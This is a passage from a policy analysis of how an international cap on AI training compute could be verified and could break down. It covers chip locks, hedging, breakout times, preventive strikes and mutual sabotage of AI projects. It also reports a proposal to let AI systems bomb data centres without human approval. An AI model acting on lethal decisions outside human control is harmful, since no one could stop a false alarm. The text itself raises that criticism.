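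The remaining design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that can enforce agreed rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, covers versions built into new chips and versions added to existing ones. Ansari points out that a single enclosure is easier to harden but also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would reduce performance.

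A state is better placed than an ordinary thief to defeat the locks, because it owns the chips and could practise on a few samples for years while complying with everything else. If its engineers found a method that took an hour per chip, 1,000 technicians working eight hours a day could unlock 500,000 chips in about two months. Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered, is the right standard for an agreement. Such hardware helps against sneakout, but in an open breakout everyone already knows about the violation, so only a lock that resists tampering adds time.

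If the lock holds, the state has to train on new chips. These arrive steadily, so the total computation they have done grows with the square of the elapsed time. At Huawei's late-2025 output of about 530,000 H100e a year, new chips alone could complete the Grok 4 run in roughly 142 days, not counting installation time. At the world's late-2026 output, they could do it in about 15 days. Locks on existing chips therefore do little for the other side unless the agreement also controls chip factories.

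A stricter design restricts a chip to approved models. An authority could certify a particular model on a particular server and issue the code for it, and the chip would not run anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that flexHEGs could enforce a list of approved models. One of Plan A's authors imagines chips with a safe model's weights built into the circuits. These chips would have no approval check to bypass, but their owners could never upgrade the model.

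As of late 2026, none of these locks is finished. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to deploy them widely, so work begun now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Retrofitting existing chips could be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one flexHEG design could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing, and *Plan A* reports that some work on converting chips to inference only is under way. Experts disagree about whether any of this will work. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

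### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A would let computing power grow enormously, so it needs a way to undo the growth. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other country. If the deal failed, each owner would wreck its own sites as it left, to keep the rival from seizing them. Each country would then fall back on an agreed reserve of stored chips.

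The plan puts the sites close to the rival because, at more distant sites, one side might successfully defend its chips, the two might fight over them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

If it worked, destroying the chips would cause a much longer delay than any described in the previous sections. It would undo the speed-up that Tom Davidson calculated for 2040, so an intelligence explosion would again take something like a year instead of less than a day, provided that methods hadn't improved much in the meantime.

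Getting the host countries to agree is an early difficulty. Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations, though their governments would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees. A critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is a soft target. The newsletter's author replies that this part is not especially hard if the economics work, which may be true for Canada. Mongolia, however, is landlocked between China and Russia, so every American chip would have to pass through or over one of them. Its entire power system is also smaller than 3 GW, while one year's chip output at the late-2026 rate would need about 25 GW.

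The plan's harder assumption is that leaders would carry it out. In his critique for Forethought, Davidson argues that fear of retaliation, which stops nuclear powers from launching missiles, would here stop each side from destroying the other's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to accept the certain loss of its own chips to punish a rival that might already have copied its new model elsewhere. To prevent a quick rebuild, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

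The whole contest might last days, so speed is also a problem. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but nobody could stop a false alarm. Friedman already fears false alarms with humans in charge. A third power makes things worse, because if Europe's data centres stood within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

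The reserve also depends on trust. Davidson puts the 2040 split of computing power at 35% for the United States and 20% for China, while the reserve would follow the old split of 80% to 8%. Carrying out the threat of destruction would take China from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it, so Beijing would have a strong reason not to do it. The stored chips would also age. If designs improve 1.35-fold a year, a chip sealed in 2029 would do about a twenty-seventh of the work of one made in 2040. Both sides would want to swap in newer chips, and each swap would give them a chance to add more than agreed. Hidden chips would survive the destruction, and they would matter more if the reserve were smaller.

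### Delay gained for civilian use lost

The table ranks the measures for a country that has a million H100e and whose factories, if unrestricted, make 530,000 more a year. The target is again a training run the size of Grok 4's, which this country could finish in 15 days if no measures were in place.

| Measure | Days added | Civilian use lost | Days added per 1% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked chips, if the lock holds | 127 | 5% | 25 |
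| Chips with a model built in | 127 | 30% | 4 |
| Bandwidth limits | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Separate sites | 15 | 5% | 3 |
| Sealing 90% of chips | 81 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Sealing half | 15 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Locked chips, if engineers defeat the lock in advance | 0 | 5% | 0 |

The rows for sealing are calculated from the formula, assuming reinstallation takes 90 days, and the 127 days is calculated from the assumed factory output. Nearly everything else is judgement, especially the estimates of lost civilian use, which nobody has measured for the locks, bandwidth limits or separate sites. If bandwidth limits reduced civilian use by 30% instead of 10%, they would be only slightly better than sealing 90% of the chips.

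Locks rank first or last among these measures, depending on how cautious the planner is. They may be excellent value on average, but a planner who needs a guaranteed minimum delay can't count on a lock that the other side has had years to study. That planner would start with bandwidth limits and separate sites, which are also closer to being ready for use.

Foreign siting doesn't fit the table. It costs civilian users little while the deal lasts and nearly all their computing if it fails.

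When an agreement uses several measures, the total delay may be shorter than the sum of the individual delays. Some technicians can reconnect cables at one site while others unpack sealed chips at another, so a 30-day measure and an 81-day measure together might add little more than 81 days. But chips whose locks remain unbroken still can't be used for training after they are reconnected.

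## How states could hedge while complying with a cap

A state is *hedging* when it prepares for a fast breakout while complying with the agreement. It can keep power supplies and buildings ready, keep its best engineers together, and plan how it would train a forbidden model. Most of the evidence on how hedging affects other countries comes from states that could have built nuclear weapons but didn't.

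### Japan and Iran

Forecasters in the 1960s feared that dozens of countries would get nuclear weapons. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) gives the United States most of the credit for preventing this by encouraging restraint, but argues that some of the countries were hedging and might resume weapons work if circumstances changed.

The political scientist Vipin Narang later sorted hedgers into three types, summarized in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022), Shaw's review of his book. A *technical hedger* faces no acute threat and develops useful technology just in case. An *insurance hedger* faces a threat but has a great power's formal guarantee, and would build a bomb if that guarantee failed. A *hard hedger* faces a threat without a protector, but holds back because its politicians can't agree to go further.

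Japan is the standard example of an insurance hedger. It accepts international inspections and could make bomb material in its civilian plants. Estimates of how long it would need to build a crude bomb range from under six months to two years, according to Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Shaw reports that whenever Japan's security has worsened, its leaders have publicly hinted that it could build nuclear weapons, and the United States has renewed its promise to protect it.

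Iran hoped for similar leverage from its enrichment plants. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) quotes its former president Rafsanjani as saying that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the fuel cycle. Iran was nonetheless at war for twelve days in June 2025, and JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) also refers to American action in February 2026. Iran had hidden enrichment plants and enriched uranium far beyond what its reactors needed, which made its restraint hard to believe. But Japan was also allied with the United States, so comparing it with Iran can't show how much openness achieved by itself.

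The United States and China have no protector, so under an AI cap they would be closest to hard hedgers. Some U.S. allies might be insurance hedgers, which would stay out of frontier training as long as Washington shared its models with them.

### What studies of nuclear latency find

Scholars use the term *nuclear latency* for a country's ability to build a bomb when it doesn't have one. Fuhrmann describes several ways latency could deter an attack. A country can threaten to build a bomb if someone attacks it, or to build one and use it before the war ends. It can also leave rivals unsure whether it already has one. All of these deter less than a finished arsenal because the punishment may come late. Fuhrmann thinks latency helps against a fast invasion only if the country is days from a bomb.

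To test the theory, he and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 33 countries. In one test, they measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in voting after one rival gained such a plant with the change in similar pairs where neither did. The rivals' positions became 8–12% more similar for at least six years if the country that gained the plant wasn't racing for a bomb, but 10–32% less similar if it was.

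In other tests, latent countries that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those that raced faced preventive attacks and arms races. In a separate database compiled with Sarah Kreps, Fuhrmann counts eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

Whitlark and Mehta (2019) are more sceptical in *Hedging Our Bets*, where they say they think the deterrent benefits of latency may be overstated. Of the 32 states they count as having had latency, 22 never got the bomb. Seventeen of those 22 had a weapons programme at some point, and only five had purely civilian programmes. In their statistical analysis, rivalries, alliances and economic capacity explain which states acquire latency, while energy needs generally don't. Their doubts about deterrence can be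 consistent with Fuhrmann's results, which show opposite effects for restrained and racing programmes, because an average over all latent states would mix the two.

The voting result is weak evidence about war, though. A worsening rivalry could cause a country both to race for a bomb and to vote differently, and the method can't fully separate the rivalry's effect on votes from the bomb program's. Fuhrmann also coded what each country was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed, so he treats the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

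### Lawful preparations for an AI breakout

Nobody has tried to detect hedging under an AI agreement, so the signs in this table are inferences from how developers build and train models.

| What the state keeps | Innocent explanation | Sign of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| A large inference fleet | Customers need capacity at peak hours | Many chips stay idle even at the busiest times, or have fast links that serving doesn't need |
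| Spare power and data-centre shells | Power takes years to arrange, so companies order early | The state pays for sites without tenants, beyond what its permitted chips could use |
| Idle chip plants | The owner expects demand to return | The plant holds current AI chip designs and a stock of high-bandwidth memory |
| Teams on permitted research | They work on safety, medicine or cheaper inference | Specialists in running huge clusters stay on with nothing large to run |
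| Stored weights and data | Customers use the models, and researchers want an archive | The archive includes files useful only for resuming training |
| Training plans | Officials want to know how a rival might break out | The plans include tested code, named staff and reserved clusters |

Stored models offer one of the clearer tests of whether a state is hedging. Serving a model requires only its weights. To resume training where it stopped, engineers also want the *optimiser state*, a set of running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter. With common methods, these take up about twice as much space as the weights. A company has little reason to keep them for a model it has promised not to train further, although it might have archived everything.

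To detect hedging by research teams, inspectors would need access to the work itself, such as a laboratory's job logs and internal messages, which could show whether a group nominally working on medicine was rehearsing a large training run. An empty data-centre shell is easier to find but is weaker evidence of intent. At the power draw estimated earlier for training, a state limited to 500,000 H100e needs about 0.6 GW. If it keeps 2 GW ready, it has room for about a million more chips, but it would still have to obtain them.

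The preparations that save the most time may also be the hardest to detect, and a state could make them without acquiring extra chips. In the earlier invented example of a 27-week breakout, eight weeks of gathering chips overlapped with sixteen weeks of experiments, so gathering the chips in advance would save nothing by itself. Settling the training method in advance would cut the breakout to about 19 weeks, and doing both would cut it to 11. If the state also had a stored model that needed only post-training, the breakout would take about seven weeks.

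No single sign is strong evidence that a state is preparing to break out. If each sign is twice as common in a state that is preparing as in one that isn't, one sign doubles the odds of preparation. Four signs would raise the odds sixteenfold if they were independent, but they aren't, because any country with a large AI industry will have spare power, big research teams and archives. A better guide might be what Fuhrmann calls single-use work, such as preparing a nuclear test site. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a full rehearsal of a forbidden training run.

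### Deterrence by the ability to rearm

Some hedging might make an agreement safer. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument in his 1962 article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". Countries that give up their weapons still know how to make them, so the prospect of a rival rearming would continue to deter them. In 1984 Jonathan Schell turned this idea into a proposal that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. Michael Mazarr developed it in the 1990s under the name *virtual nuclear arsenals*. No warhead would be ready to launch by accident, but an aggressor would still have to expect nuclear retaliation.

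For AI, the argument is that a government can join a cap more easily if it knows it could recover quickly if others cheated. A potential cheat would also expect to gain less, because its rivals could soon follow. Plan A's agreed reserve of stored chips would work partly like a virtual arsenal, since both sides would fall back on it if the deal collapsed.

The threat to resume racing deters only a government that would rather not race. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, it would deter China in any case, but it would deter the United States only if Washington put the chance of catastrophe above 29%. Nuclear latency also deters because a bomb is terrible even if it arrives a year late, whereas a second-place AI might be of little use against a rival that already had a better one.

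Schelling also worried about the race to rearm. A nation that thought its opponent might hurry, he wrote, "might consider 'preventive war' to forestall its opponent's dominance". Kenneth Waltz argued that states would rush to rebuild their weapons for fear that another would exploit a brief monopoly. The strategist Michael Quinlan objected that virtual deterrence requires leaders everywhere to think several moves ahead, and he thought it imprudent to count on that. Ford (2024) nevertheless grants in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* that countries on the brink of a weapon seem to gain some deterrence, though Ford had earlier argued that finished weapons surely count for more than potential ones.

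### When mutual hedging shortens the warning

An example shows why both arguments have merit. Suppose a breakout takes 24 months without hedging and six with it. The other side needs three months to detect the violation and two more to decide, and then starts its own breakout.

| Who hedged | Violator finishes | Other side finishes | Time left to stop the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | month 24 | month 29 | 19 months |
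| Only the violator | month 6 | month 29 | 1 month |
| Only the other side | month 24 | month 11 | 19 months |
| Both | month 6 | month 11 | 1 month |

Each government is better off hedging, whatever the other does. If its rival has hedged, hedging cuts the lead the rival would gain by violating the cap from 23 months to five. If its rival hasn't hedged, hedging lets it overtake the rival after a violation. But when both hedge, the violator's lead is the same five months as when neither does, and the time for sanctions or negotiation shrinks from 19 months to one. A false alarm also becomes more dangerous, because a government that waits a few weeks for better evidence may have no time left. It would have reason to start racing on suspicion, and its rival would see that and start too.

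Whether this matters depends first on how much advantage a five-month lead gives. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme. If AI progress stays gradual, the side five months behind could still protect itself and would soon catch up, so cheating could be pointless if both sides hedge. If the leader's AI speeds up its own development, or can sabotage a rival's data centres, five months may be decisive, and a large compute overhang would make this worse.

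Faster detection favours hedging too. If detection and decision together took one month instead of five, the violator's lead would fall to one month, and five months would remain to stop it. Open hedging is also safer than secret hedging, because rivals can measure it. Whitlark and Mehta find that the United States is more likely to make cooperative overtures to latent states whose programmes are in the open. In 2009 Schelling imagined a published schedule, backed by inspections, of how many nuclear weapons each government could mobilise and how soon. Shaw notes that the difficulty of measuring latency was an obstacle. A schedule for AI could at least list computation. A state with 500,000 H100e at 40% utilisation could do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in its first month and three times that by the end of the third. The schedule could not reliably cover methods, which account for much of the time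 that hedging saves.

The number of hedgers also matters. Whitlark and Mehta expect nuclear latency to spread because the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits the technology, and they warn that arms races become more likely as neighbours' programmes threaten more states. An AI cap that gives every country an allowance of chips could have the same effect if governments treat the allowance as a target. Two hedgers might watch each other closely enough to avoid a panic, but among ten, a violation by one could prompt the others to break out too.

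In the table, an honest party does best when it has hedged and the violator has not. An agreement could try to give both governments that position by having a neutral country hold spare chips and release them only to the side that had been betrayed. A violator would then start with its small permitted stock, while its rival received enough chips to overtake it. The main difficulty would be deciding who had cheated. With only a few months of warning, the neutral country would have to decide within weeks, whereas the IAEA's inquiry into Iran's uranium traces took about two years.

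## Short breakout times and the incentive to strike first

When a breakout takes less time than detection and response together, a government that waits for proof acts too late. Suppose a rival could break out in six months, and other governments need three months to detect the violation and five more for sanctions to take effect. They would have to start imposing sanctions by the end of the first month, two months before they have convincing evidence. A strike by missiles or malware might take only a few weeks to prepare, so they could still wait for proof before ordering one. Short breakout times therefore push governments to act on suspicion or to use force. If the breakout takes less time than detection, even a strike would come too late unless it was ordered before there was proof.

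### Preemption and prevention

A government attacks *preemptively* when it believes its enemy is about to attack. It attacks *preventively* when the enemy isn't about to attack but is growing stronger, so that fighting now looks better than fighting later. Karl Mueller of RAND notes that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually isn't (in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks an AI race is more likely to lead to a preventive war than a preemptive one.

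A strike against a suspected AI breakout would be hard to classify. A training run isn't an armed attack, but if the finished model could disable another country's defences within weeks, that country's leaders would probably call the danger imminent.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called the fear behind preemption the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

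The table gives invented payoffs for one of two governments in a similar position. The other government has the same payoffs. "Strike" means attacking the rival's data centres.

| Choice | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, if a breakout takes years | 10 | 3 |
| Strike, if a breakout takes years | 6 | 2 |
| Wait, if a breakout takes weeks | 10 | 0 |
| Strike, if a breakout takes weeks | 9 | 2 |

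If a breakout takes years, the victim can rebuild before the attacker gains much, and waiting is better whatever the rival does. If it takes weeks, the attacker can finish its own forbidden model while the victim is still repairing the damage. Waiting is then best only if the rival also waits. With a probability p that the rival strikes, striking pays when

9(1 − p) + 2p > 10(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

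Each government therefore holds back as long as it puts the chance of attack below one in three. But each knows that the other is making the same calculation. A government that sees a 20% chance that its rival will attack out of hostility must also add the chance that the rival will attack out of fear, and the total could exceed one in three. If striking first against a waiting rival were worth 11 instead of 9, both governments would attack whatever they believed about each other's plans, and each would end up with 2 instead of 10.

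The political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why governments fight when a deal would spare both of them the cost. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. A deal may exist that both sides prefer to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it, and the other knows this. For surprise attacks, a stable deal exists only if

chance of winning when striking first − chance when striking second ≤ the two sides' combined costs of war,

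with costs measured as a share of what is at stake. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, the advantage is 0.3. War that costs each side a fifth of the stakes (0.4 in total) leaves room for a deal, while war that costs each a tenth doesn't. Nuclear weapons make the cost side enormous. Malware is cheap, so governments that would never bomb each other's data centres might still sabotage them.

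The preventive motive for striking first comes from an expected shift in power. A country close to a decisive AI could promise not to exploit it, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the AI. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight before the shift. A cap on compute is meant to prevent the shift, but it reassures the rival only as long as the rival trusts that it would have enough warning of a breakout to respond.

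### Iran, before and after June 2025

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. The agency also thought Iran almost certainly wasn't building a bomb, and the director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran's supreme leader hadn't authorised one.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June. But Israel began bombing that day, and nobody from the IAEA has seen the plant since. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

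Israel's defence minister called the attack on Iran preemptive. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. He didn't claim that an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, so by the usual definitions the strikes were mainly preventive.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Outsiders can't tell which assessment is right. IAEA inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost daily before the attack, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In mid-November 2026 they still had no access to the bombed sites. They can't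 locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or about 8,600 kg of less enriched material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the highly enriched uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that a failure to verify isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

In September 2025 Iran agreed to inspections of its undamaged facilities, but it stopped applying the agreement after European governments brought back UN sanctions (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). A third round of talks between the United States and Iran ended without a deal on 26 February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). A second war began two days later, and its targets included nuclear facilities. The fighting wound down in April.

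In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when the council met, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda. By November Trump was suggesting he didn't need a deal.

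The timing of Israel's 2025 attack on Iran counts against a simple link between short breakout times and war. Iran's breakout time was already down to about a week in March 2022, and Israel waited more than three years. The short breakout time made waiting harder to defend, but it can't explain why Israel attacked when it did. The main change by 2025 was that Israel had a better opportunity, because it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

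The strikes also ended anyone's ability to measure the breakout time, which had been short, and a second war followed within nine months. Similarly, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started running, and Iraq soon began a secret programme that inspectors missed for nine years.

The Business Times notes that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Under an AI cap, a register of declared data centres would also be a list of targets, so a government that has seen what happened to Iran may hesitate to fill it in honestly.

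Unlike the United States and China, though, Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would also have needed months or more to turn its uranium into a usable weapon, so even a one-week breakout time left others some time to act. The case is better evidence about what a strong state may do to a weaker one than about how two nuclear powers would treat each other.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

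*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn this danger into a source of stability. It proposes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

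Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens everyone else whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so other states have a reason to stop the project. They could begin with espionage, then covertly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Defending a project would be very hard, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading powers.

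MAIM helps meet the warning condition by shortening the response time. If sabotage can stop a training run within days, a breakout time of a few weeks might be enough, provided someone notices the run. MAIM does little against a covert project that nobody has found.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. Yet several measures they recommend for keeping MAIM stable would fit easily into an agreement: inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, joint off-switches, and an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) favours a moratorium, but it notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that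 the members of one should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The two camps differ most over how much AI development to allow before anyone uses force.

### Red lines, dispersed compute and escalation

One objection is that MAIM has no clear trigger. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that MAD relies on an unmistakable red line, a nuclear attack, while AI progress has no such moment. MIRI adds that MAIM depends on a level of progress that others can monitor and interrupt before it is too late. METR's review of Anthropic's models took sixteen weeks with the company's help, which suggests that a hostile government might not recognize dangerous progress in time.

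Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the powers should agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous training from everyday use. Mueller sees a drawback in precise red lines, since an opponent can safely go right up to them. Leaders also dislike binding themselves, and both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. A legal cap on training would help MAIM here, because crossing it is a definite event even if nobody knows how dangerous the resulting model is.

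Dispersed computing power is another difficulty. Mueller doubts that a few small strikes could cripple the American AI industry, which is large and has many duplicated parts. Data centres have been targets in war (Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026), but destroying a few is not the same as stopping a national programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that saboteurs don't need to destroy the chips, because they can recruit insiders, corrupt a model's weights or threaten something other than AI.

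The same strategy claims that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. That helps the saboteur delay a rival, but it undermines deterrence. A government that blames its failed run on a software fault has no new reason to expect sabotage if it tries again. If it suspects sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. Mueller also warns that threats of retaliation rarely deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, so covert sabotage might become common without preventing any bid for dominance.

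For two nuclear powers, the most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Mueller points out that a country losing the race might gladly accept an exchange in which both sides lose their AI projects, because the leader loses more. To deter that country, the leader would have to threaten it with greater harm than damage to its AI sector. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the danger by putting data centres far from cities and developing cyberattacks that could be used instead of missiles. However, their diagram of an American crash programme shows extreme escalation as the typical outcome.

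*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it, so governments should concentrate on making it safer. This is a good answer to critics who find the idea distasteful, but a weaker one to those who think the threats will fail or escalate, because states may be tempted to attack without being able to build stable deterrence on that temptation.

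### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that shape pressure for preventive war and applied them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

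Both versions also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack in order to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to guess. During the American nuclear monopoly, Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons, but the United States didn't follow his advice. For a compute cap, the finding implies that the danger of war may continue after a successful breakout, because the state that broke out could attack others to stop them from catching up.

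Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the best reason for expecting restraint. He doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike against well-protected nuclear forces reliable, because nobody could test such a complex operation beforehand. He thinks a premeditated attempt is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis. He even sees a possible benefit in cyberweapons, because a commander who can't be sure his own systems are free of enemy software has less confidence in any complicated attack.

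Beliefs may matter more than capabilities, however. RAND also ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, which would have shortened the response time but removed steps that catch mistakes.

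Governments will accept a strict cap on AI compute only if they believe that AI could be decisive, but that belief also makes them more willing to attack a country they suspect of cheating. The newsletter Import AI asks whether informing leaders about powerful AI could itself make war more likely.

### How an agreement could break down

One of Plan A's authors gives a slowdown a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is about 7% a year, 29% over five years and 75% over twenty.

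One co-author considers a breakdown of the deal a bigger danger than covert projects, which he gives a risk of about 20%. He thinks outcomes would be slightly better after a breakdown than after a covert project overtakes the deal, by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing the 50% risk of a breakdown by that factor still leaves 38%, nearly twice the covert risk. He also thinks an ineffective pause can be worse than none if it uses up political will and a lead over rivals while more chips accumulate.

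The estimate is a judgement, and past treaties give only a rough check on it. The 1972 treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted thirty-one, and the Washington Naval Treaty lasted fourteen. The United States left the Iran deal less than two and a half years after its limits took effect. One of these four failed within ten years, a rate below 50%, but I chose well-known treaties that governments had managed to conclude and ratify, and none restricted anything as valuable to ordinary business as computing power.

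The gradual decay of an agreement may be more dangerous than its sudden end. Suppose that a breakout takes twelve months, detection three and response eight, which leaves one month to spare. If one side starts turning inspectors away and detection then takes six months, the response comes two months too late, even though nobody has violated the cap. Iran followed this path when it shut out the inspectors' cameras while enriching more and more uranium, so outsiders grew more afraid of the programme each year while knowing less about it. Better algorithms would also reduce the margin under an AI cap, by shortening the breakout time.

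Kreps raises a related objection to any slowdown. She argues that the main danger is a long ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. A pause would lengthen that period, but it would also bring in inspectors, who could reduce the ambiguity. Her objection is much stronger against a pause whose verification has begun to fail.

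### Crisis measures and longer warning

*Notification rules* are the easiest place to start. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day ahead. AI powers could similarly announce large permitted runs, movements of chips and planned camera outages. These rules would mainly prevent false alarms. They would do less to catch cheating, since a cheat can send false notices, but an unannounced run would itself be suspicious, which might shorten detection time a little.

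The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could fail if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. The channel is still worth having, because it costs almost nothing and a quick explanation could keep an accidental cyberattack from escalating.

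Agreed *graduated responses* could do more, especially if the early steps are fast and reversible. An agreement could require the accused country to switch off a disputed cluster while inspectors examine it. An innocent country would lose only a few days of computing, because the chips would stay in their racks. If the country refused, other governments would have more reason to suspect a violation. Governments currently lack a peaceful response that is almost as quick as a strike, and this would give them one. It wouldn't stop an open breakout, because a state that has just expelled the inspectors won't switch off its chips on request.

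Resilience reduces what a first strike, or a rival's lead, can achieve. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI sector and better means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Mueller notes that most such protection doesn't threaten anyone else. But making the AI sector more resilient conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. Protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems avoids that conflict, since a rival can stop a training run without being able to destroy them.

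If the violator refuses to cooperate, only a longer breakout time still helps. In the example at the start of this section, raising it from six months to twelve would leave four months after three months of detection and five of sanctions. A longer breakout time wouldn't remove every motive for preventive war. Israel bombed Osirak when an Iraqi bomb was still years away, because it expected an attack to become harder once the reactor was running. The other side also has to believe that the breakout time is longer. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress, so the United States and China would gain more from a twelve-month estimate calculated jointly by their experts than from a longer one that only one of them accepted.
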